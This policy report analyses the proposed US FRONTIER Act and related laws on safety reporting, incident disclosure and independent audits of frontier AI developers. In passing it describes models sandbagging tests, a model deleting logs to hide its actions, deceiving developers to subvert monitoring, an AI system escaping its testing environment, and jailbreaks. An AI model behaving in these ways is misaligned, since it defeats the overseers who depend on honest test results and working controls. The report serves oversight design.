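# How federal regulators, Congress and independent auditors could share information about frontier AI companies

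## Who knows what about frontier AI companies today?

Frontier AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. To judge whether such a firm keeps its models safe, an outsider needs information held mostly by the firm, such as how a model behaved in testing, what employees use it for before release, and how well the firm guards it against theft. Three outside parties in the United States have reason to want this information. Federal agencies would have to act in an emergency. Congress writes the law and oversees the agencies. Independent auditors use access to non-public information to check a firm's safety claims or practices.

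No federal statute requires a frontier AI company to send safety reports to the government or submit to a safety audit. As of December 2026, outsiders learn about these companies from voluntary arrangements, a few state laws and what the companies choose to publish. The most detailed proposal to change this is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced on 23 July 2026. Trahan is rewriting the bill, which has not become law.

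### What each party can see

A developer has the model, the test logs, the incident records and the staff who can explain them, but even its knowledge is limited. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits, says more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

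The federal government gets some information about frontier AI companies through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department. The center already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Officials therefore see only what a company agrees to show them, and a company can legally decline.

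Congress can hold hearings, write letters and issue subpoenas, but no statute gives it regular safety reports from the companies. Its members rely a good deal on personal contacts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House that intends to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or an attacker compromises one, by calling on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. That may work well at times, but it depends on those contacts responding.

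Federal law gives auditors no right of entry to frontier AI companies. A company invites them, agrees the terms and can end the arrangement. The profession is also young. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists several things that federal legislation would depend on but that do not yet exist, including evaluation methods, measures for loss of control and a body of certified assessors.

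### Why publication cannot settle a safety claim

A developer might say that its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. To check this, a reader would want the testers' questions, the model's answers with its safeguards switched off, the rules the filter uses to block requests, and a record of how long skilled people spent trying to get around it. Publishing all of that would reveal the dangerous answers and how to evade the filter. Security claims are hard to check publicly for the same reason. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, has the model, so a full account of how a company protects them would be useful to a thief.

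Some secrecy is therefore legitimate, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the grounds for it. A developer could remove passages from a published report to protect trade secrets, its risk-prevention mechanisms, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. But readers of the published version cannot tell whether a missing passage describes a pathogen or an embarrassing test result. The bill would require the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, keep the original for at least five years, and send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

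That reader needs technical skill as well as access. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the testers gave up early, or that the model detected the test and performed below its ability. A summary table looks the same in all three cases, so the reader must be able to examine the logs, question the staff and perhaps rerun the test to tell them apart.

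Companies usually publish safety information about a model when they release it. But they can start using a model internally well before releasing it, and may never release it at all. Someone who relies on release documents learns nothing about models the company hasn't released.

### What is in force in December 2026

The two voluntary arrangements at the federal level are the testing relationship with the Commerce Department's center and the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump. AP reports that it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". In a joint statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Obernolte and Trahan called the accord "an important step". A signatory that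 dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president but would not violate any statute.

Binding duties on frontier AI companies come from state law. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework (their written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication and incident-reporting duties. Illinois also has a frontier-safety statute, SB-315.

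The Trump administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Trump responded in December with Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission said in a draft policy statement that existing federal law overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Only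 Congress could settle the matter by statute, so what happens to state laws has been the main dispute over every draft federal bill.

### From discussion draft to bill

Obernolte and Trahan released their first attempt, the Great American AI Act, as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It covered workforce policy, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier safety. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft's frontier duties applied to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model, and that for three years it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

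Few groups that cared about state law liked the trade. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised the preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the draft turned a floor under state legislation into a "federal ceiling". The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic body, said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Two software and technology trade associations supported it, though the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also listed industry groups among the opponents.

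Seven weeks later the sponsors, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the frontier-safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would publish a report on each new model it deploys and would notify the government of critical safety incidents. These are compromise of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer.
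- A *large frontier developer* has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It would register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit, an outside check of whether it follows that framework.
- A *very large frontier developer* has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor with a federal licence to judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which is a harder question than whether the company follows its own rules.

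The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. Its author had complained that the June draft considered only revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales could train frontier models without any obligations. The post credits the July bill with fixing this, but the fix is partial. The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would have to report its incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

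### Would stricter state laws survive?

The July bill has a narrower preemption clause than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors and their own purchasing rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing statutes. The July bill also drops the three-year limit, so the narrower ban would last indefinitely.

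Those three areas are the only ones through which any government now receives information about AI companies by legal compulsion. The July bill sets no delay for preemption, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year before their first compliance audit. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take the work. States could therefore lose their power to demand reports some months before a federal office was ready to receive any. The Institute for Security and Technology warned of this sequence in June. AVERI repeated the point about the July bill, asking that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

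Trahan's revision would fundamentally change the clause. On 19 November 2026 her office released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill and said the full text would follow "in the coming weeks". Broadband Breakfast reports that the summary provides for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. The outlet also raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state might, for instance, require faster reports but about fewer kinds of incidents. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

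### Who wants what

The sponsors started from the same bargain, that companies would accept outside scrutiny in return for one national rulebook. Obernolte stressed clear rules and American leadership when he introduced the bill, and Trahan spoke of "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A federal floor would give up much of the benefit of a single rulebook, since a company would still have to meet the strictest state's rules. This may be why Obernolte has held back, though neither account gives his reasons.

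Industry groups have prioritized uniform rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the laws at issue here, which concern a few very large developers. CCIA head Matt Schruers has also warned that rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

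Among groups concerned with AI safety, the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, won over several critics of the June draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but still "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. He then called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting flaws he would like to see fixed. That praise appears in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, a press release that collects supportive statements, but even there AVERI and the advocacy group Encode AI say that important problems remain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is less favorable, objecting to the preemption clause and to the lack of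 any route for whistleblowers, whom the June draft had protected. That omission matters here because an employee may be the only person both able and willing to report that an official account is false.

The White House wants to preempt state AI laws with as little new federal regulation as possible. Its legislative framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and opposed any new federal body with power to regulate AI broadly, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would give an Under Secretary rulemaking power over frontier developers alone, so it is debatable whether the bill conflicts with that position. Bullock thinks the administration's attitude has shifted markedly since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The September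 accord partly fits that view, since it accepts outside auditors in principle but gives them no legal force.

### The new Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and someone will have to reintroduce it.

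A new Congress takes over that day. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the November midterms, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Trahan could pass a bill through that House without Republican votes. Democrats would need Republican votes in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, and in both chambers to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each. A floor for state law probably makes the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to enact.

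It will also compete with other proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell has a framework with mandatory incident reporting, Representative Ted Lieu wants companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. In early December, AP found no agreement among lawmakers on whether federal rules should displace state ones. Purser of AVERI nonetheless sees "real dealmaking potential", partly because new state laws are adding to the pressure on Washington.

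### What the July bill would move

Until Trahan publishes her full text, the July bill is the only complete version of the FRONTIER Act. The table lists the bill's main information channels. Most lead to the Under Secretary, whose agency would receive much more detail than Congress. State attorneys general who opted in would receive many of the same reports as the Under Secretary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in the last row, audits federal agencies for Congress.

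| Sender | What it would send | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Report on a new or substantially modified model | The public; the Under Secretary gets an unredacted copy | At or before deployment |
| Any frontier developer | Critical safety incident report | Under Secretary | Within 72 hours of reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Large frontier developer | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Under Secretary | Every 3 months, or on another agreed schedule |
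| Large frontier developer | Redacted compliance audit report | The public, Under Secretary, Attorney General | Yearly, within 30 days of receiving it |
| IVO | Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | Under Secretary and the developer, simultaneously | At least every 6 months |
| IVO | Referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Within 72 hours of its determination |
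| Under Secretary | Anonymised, aggregated incident information | Congress and the President | Yearly, starting by 1 January 2028 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Emergency orders restricting a model, with the reasons | Four congressional committees | Within 3 days |
| GAO | Report on the market for IVOs and their independence | Two congressional committees | Yearly |

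## What would developers have to report to the federal government?

Section 4 of the July bill covers what developers would publish or file without going through an auditor. Smaller frontier developers would have to provide only the reports on new models and on critical safety incidents, while large ones would have to meet every requirement in the section. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision would widen these duties. So far, though, only the July bill is worded precisely enough to examine clause by clause.

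### The published safety framework

A large frontier developer would have to write a safety framework, follow it and post it on its website. The deadline is a year after enactment, or 90 days after the company first meets the size test if that comes later. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists nine subjects for the framework. The company would explain how it

- draws on accepted standards and practices,
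- sets the risk thresholds it tests models against,
- tests whether a model crosses them,
- decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally,
- brings in outside assessors,
- updates the framework,
- protects model weights,
- responds to incidents, and
- makes its own staff follow the rules.

Most of the reporting requirements concern procedure. The company would pick its own thresholds, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary would review those requirements every year. The company would review its framework yearly and have 30 days to publish a justification for any significant change. The government would get a separate copy only if the company redacted something, in which case the Under Secretary would receive the full version.

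The government learns little about any particular model from a framework, which is useful mainly as a standard for judging the company's later conduct. For example, if a company has written that it will not use a model internally once the model can do most of the work of a cyberattack, an official who later reads an incident report can ask whether the company kept that commitment.

The July bill drops a requirement from the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have made companies describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. California's SB-53 requires the same description. The July list keeps only the decision whether to use a model internally, and leaves the rest to confidential summaries. The Under Secretary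 could restore the description through the minimum requirements. Otherwise, if the federal act displaced California's law, large developers would no longer have to publish it.

### A report at each deployment

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Substantial modifications include releasing the weights or adding a feature that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties for use. Giving it to an outside tester or using it in-house doesn't count.

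Much of the report is ordinary product information: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. The safety information covers each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the company's framework, its results, and how much third parties were involved.

The July bill would require reports to include assessments conducted under "the frontier AI framework at issue", but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller frontier developer could apparently publish a report with no risk results.

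A company may also delay the public version if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, for example to an intelligence agency. It may then wait to publish until the first deployment without such obligations, but it must still send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment begins. This is one of the few places in section 4 where the government would know about a model and the public would not.

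A company may not knowingly give false information or a false impression in a deployment report, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. This rule doesn't cover incident reports or internal-use summaries. A general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, already makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully lie to a federal agency about something material, but prosecutors have to prove intent, and they could rarely do that with a vague or selective summary.

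### Critical safety incidents

Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. That period would start when the company learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the company could not wait for its own investigation to finish. If an engineer found on Monday morning that an unknown account had copied part of a model's weights, the report would be due on Thursday morning, even though forensic work might take weeks. The company could amend the report later. Under the June draft, the company would have had 15 days from the day it "discovers" the incident, and it could have argued that it discovered nothing until the forensic team was sure.

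The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The July bill specifies little else about the contents. The Under Secretary could use regulations to ask for more, such as the model's name, the relevant logs and what the company has done since.

Developers would have to report four kinds of event. The first is someone accessing, altering or copying a model's weights without authorisation, even if nobody is hurt. California requires developers to report a weight theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. That makes the state's rule nearly useless as a warning, because someone who has just stolen a model has probably not yet used it on anyone. An agency that hears of a theft within three days might still help trace the copy or warn other companies about the method.

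Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which presumably means harm on the scale set out in the bill's definition of that term. Officials would hear of such an event from the news well before the report arrived, but the company could add an account of the model's part in it.

The bill does not define the third kind, loss of control. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin (R-Indiana) pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. She called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Whether a developer would have to report that incident depends on what "loss of control" means. A company that shut the system down within an hour might say it never lost control. A rule defining the term would settle more cases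 than any change to the 72-hour deadline. California uses the same phrase, again only where the event causes death or bodily injury.

Finally, a company must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if the deception harms no one. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". For example, a company may have to report a coding model that deletes a log during routine work to hide what it did, but not one that does so in a test built to tempt it. Excluding such tests makes sense, since companies run them constantly and want their models to fail in them rather than elsewhere. The condition about risk is harder to defend, because the company decides whether the risk rose materially and has reasons to conclude that it did not.

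A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours. The July bill applies the 72-hour reporting duty "except as provided in" this rule, which could be read as letting the developer tell law enforcement instead of the Under Secretary. The sponsors probably didn't intend the specialist office to miss the most serious cases, and a few more words in the bill would remove the ambiguity.

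Members of the public, including employees, could also use the incident channel and report confidentially. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else, so an employee who contradicts the company's account has no assurance that an official will read their report. The channel also includes no protection against retaliation.

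### Why internal use is included

Before a model's release, a company's staff may use it with fewer filters and give it access to the company's code and servers. Theft, deception and loss of control can happen in that period. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that models used internally can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them, and that there is already evidence of this.

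Under the July bill, a large developer would send the Under Secretary "a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use" at least every three months, or on another schedule the two agree to in writing. The summary would be confidential, and within the agency only staff with a specific need to know could read it. State attorneys general who opt in would receive both the summary and the incident reports.

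The duty is stronger than in the June draft, which required the government to set up a channel for such reports but did not require anyone to use it. It is still weak, because the developer summarizes its own assessment and the bill does not list what the summary must contain. A company could comply without stating how many unreleased models it uses, what they do, or which employees can access them. In the three months between filings, a model might go from its first internal test to writing much of the company's code. Smaller frontier developers would send no summaries, so the government would learn of their internal models only after an incident.

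### Registration and penalties

Starting one year after enactment, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would list the company's names and addresses, three points of contact, and its owners. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company would have to name only holders of 50% or more. Securities law already requires anyone who holds more than 5% of a publicly traded company to identify themselves, which may explain the difference.

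The ownership data would help officials find out whether a foreign investor had a large stake in a private laboratory. The contact details would give the government a person to call in an emergency, which is perhaps the more practical benefit. The Under Secretary would publish the list of registered companies without the contact details, and the bill doesn't require the ownership data to be published. Companies would renew the statement every year, or sooner if a model changed hands or the information changed materially.

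When registering, a company would have to give the government information about itself but not about its models, not even a list of those it has trained or is training.

A developer that breaks the reporting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the July bill treats each day as a separate violation. Filing an incident report ten days late could cost a developer up to $10 million. The penalty for operating without registration is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that spends billions on AI. The Under Secretary, whose office reads the reports, cannot impose either penalty. The U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to sue. This makes enforcement depend on the Justice Department's willingness to sue large AI companies.

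### How other rules compare

The closest comparisons are the June draft, the California and New York statutes, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

| Rules | Deadline for an incident report | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce | $1 million per violation, each day separate |
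| June discussion draft | 15 days from discovery | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $1 million per violation, each day separate |
| California, SB-53 | 15 days from discovery | State Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
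| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | Under the AI Act, the higher of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The July bill's 72-hour reporting deadline matches New York's and is much shorter than California's. California also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, much like the one in the July bill. The EU code sets different deadlines for different types of harm, so regulators would learn of a stolen model two days later than under the July bill and of a disrupted power grid a day sooner. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and then a final report. The July bill lets a company amend its report "as necessary" but sets no deadline for a final account, even though a company knows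 least about what went wrong in the first 72 hours.

The proposals also cover different companies. The June draft required incident reports only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue the year before, and the July bill drops that condition. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would also have developers report major incidents to the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind that draft would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The budget test would cover a well-funded laboratory without sales, which the July bill's upper tiers miss.

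All the rules in the table apply only once something happens. A separate House bill, introduced on 25 June 2026, would instead require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That could give officials time to prepare before anyone misuses the model. The FRONTIER Act covers capabilities only indirectly, through the results in deployment reports and whatever a developer chooses to put in its quarterly summary.

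There is little organised opposition to reporting in principle. Representative Sam Liccardo (D-California), quoted in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), named disclosure and transparency among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates already support. It is harder to decide how much detail to require.

### What the reports would leave out

Section 4 does not require a company to report how much compute it used to train a model, even though the act applies to a company once it has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train one. Each company would decide for itself whether it had passed the threshold, and the Under Secretary would have no figure to check.

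The federal government previously required more. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report planned and ongoing training runs above the same threshold, the results of safety tests, and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written while the order was in force, argued that developers should report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society, so that each could act on risks it would otherwise not see. The July bill revives part of that idea, concentrating on reporting to government. The EU's AI Act still requires developers to document how much compute they used in training and to give that documentation to the AI Office on request.

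The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. ARI points out that algorithms keep getting more efficient, so models trained with less compute may eventually match today's frontier. Its blueprint calls for the regulator to adjust the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Under the July bill, a company that trained a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not have to report anything to the government, even if someone stole the weights.

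The deployment report also leaves out raw evaluation data. It includes results but not the test questions, the model's answers or the hours that testers spent. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could request the materials behind an independent auditor's assessment. Section 4 gives no comparable right for anyone else.

Another way around this is to give the government access to the model itself. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (R-New York) introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day extension, and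 that a company could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. With this access, officials would no longer depend on the developer's account of its own tests, but they would see the model only shortly before release, when the developer may have already used it internally for months.

The July bill's most deliberate omission seems to be near misses. One of the three kinds of incident in the June draft was "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", whether or not harm followed. The July bill dropped it. Read literally, the June wording would have made every successful jailbreak reportable, meaning every time a user tricked a model into answering a question it should refuse. This happens so often that nobody could read all the reports. But without the clause, a company that found its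 biological-weapons filter had been switched off for a week, with no known harm, would probably not have to tell anyone. A narrower clause, limited to failures of the safeguards that a company's own framework relies on against catastrophic risk, would cover that case and exclude the jailbreaks.

The last gap concerns AI systems that do AI research. If models take over much of the work of building their successors, the next model may arrive sooner than regulators expect, and human staff may check less of what goes into it. ARI would have companies report on this every quarter, and within four business days of any material change. These reports would be modeled on those that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. ARI prefers figures that an outsider could audit, so a company would state what share of its computing power goes to autonomous research and what share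 of the resulting work a human examines. Estimates such as the number of researcher hours saved would only supplement these figures. Trahan's revision seems to be moving toward a similar approach.

Such numbers would be useful, but they could mislead. A company could report that humans review 20% of its models' research output even if the reviewers spend ten seconds on each item. ARI proposes pairing the figure with a test of whether oversight is meaningful, including whether a supervisor gets too much output, too fast, to check it properly. That test requires judgment, and someone would have to visit the company to apply it.

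### Could one office handle more?

The usual objections to collecting more information are that a small office could not keep up with it and that a single government file on every leading developer's weaknesses would attract spies. Both have some merit. The Under Secretary would have to review every report a developer files, and the fee in section 4 may cover only the cost of registration, so money for the reviews would have to come from elsewhere. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years to fund these and other duties at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A summary of how a company's safeguards failed could help an attacker, and each state attorney general who opts in would hold another copy.

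The volume of reporting, though, would depend on the kind of data. If ten companies met the test for large developers, together they would send about 40 internal-use summaries a year. Adding training compute and the number of unreleased models in use would lengthen each summary by a few lines. These figures are commercially sensitive but would hardly help anyone attack a model. Raw test logs, by contrast, are enormous, few officials could interpret them, and some contain dangerous answers from the models.

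It makes more sense for companies to keep material of that sort and for the government to have a right to inspect it. ARI proposes roughly this for its research filings. Companies would keep detailed internal records, and if a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the company or send an accredited auditor to do so. The July bill already requires companies to keep redacted material for five years, but it imposes no general duty to preserve the logs behind a deployment report or a quarterly summary. Such a duty would create no work for the Under Secretary's office until it had a reason to inspect the logs.

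How much detail companies report also depends on what happens to those that report candidly. A developer that describes a near miss gives the government, and any state attorney general who receives the report, evidence that its safeguards failed. ARI would protect companies that find and correct errors in their own filings in good faith, and would never penalise one for a truthful disclosure alone. Section 4 of the July bill would fine companies for not reporting but offers no such protection, so a company unsure whether an event qualifies would have to weigh the fine against the possible consequences of reporting it.

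## What would independent auditors see, and whom would they tell?

Developers decide how candid their own reports are, so the July bill adds two outside checks: the yearly compliance audit and, for very large developers, the assessment by a federally licensed IVO. The June draft gave both jobs to a single licensed organisation, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test its biological-weapons filter before every release. A compliance auditor would compare the test logs with the release dates and question whoever signed off. If the company ran the test each time, it would pass the audit, even if the test consisted of twenty easy questions. An IVO would have to judge whether the test was adequate.

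| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| Who does it | Any competent third party | An organisation licensed by the Under Secretary |
| How often | Yearly | Continuously, with a report at least every 6 months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, simultaneously |
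| Duty to warn the government of imminent danger | None | Within 72 hours |

### The compliance audit

The developer would have to give its compliance auditor timely access to all records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The U.S. House of Representatives text specifically requires access to unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the act. "Systems" presumably covers the models, which would let the auditor repeat a test instead of reading about it.

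In return, the developer may impose security rules that restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to take material away, and require all reading to happen on its premises. Such rules make sense for model weights, or for the answers a model gives with its filters off. But the bill does not require them to be reasonable, and the auditor's report need not mention them. An auditor who has read thousands of pages of logs without taking notes will find it hard to back up a critical finding, and readers of the report may never learn why the finding has so little evidence behind it.

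The report would state whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework, and describe and explain any material departures. It would also assess the company's internal controls, name the auditors, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe their method. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General and any state attorney general who has opted in.

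It is unclear whether federal officials could read the whole report. The audit provision gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only a redacted version, on request. The bill's general rule on redactions would probably give the Under Secretary the full report, but the Attorney General, who would have to bring any federal lawsuit, would still get only the redacted one.

That is awkward because a company that departs from its own framework would be breaking the law and could owe up to $1 million a day, so the auditor is in effect looking for evidence against its own client. A cautious company will respond by promising less in its framework, and only the Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit how little it could promise.

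The compliance auditor would report only to the developer. It would have no duty to warn the government about anything it found, however dangerous, and the bill lets the developer impose confidentiality terms with no exception for such warnings. An auditor who discovered an unreported theft of model weights would have to rely on the developer to file the incident report.

Compliance auditors would need experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but would not need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Since the bill does not define "financial interest", a firm might be able to advise a developer on writing its framework and then audit the developer's compliance with it.

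The first auditors may not find much. A developer would have a year after enactment both to publish its framework and to hire its auditor, so the auditor could start work with no record of compliance to examine. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

### Judging whether safeguards are adequate

An IVO would have much the same right of access, but the developer would have less room to limit it. The developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would describe in its report any material limit on its access. The assessment would cover models in internal use as well as released ones, so an IVO could examine an unreleased model that the Under Secretary knew about only from a quarterly summary.

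An IVO would apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. For example, an IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic. The more useful a model is, the more risk the test allows. No accepted method exists for estimating the benefits or the risk, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a technical mistake.

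ARI's blueprint would let the government delegate the technical task of checking whether a company follows its framework. The government would still judge adequacy itself, because the blueprint treats that as a matter of public policy. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more favourable to IVOs. In the statements collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, he argues that IVOs would let oversight evolve as fast as the technology, which static rules cannot do.

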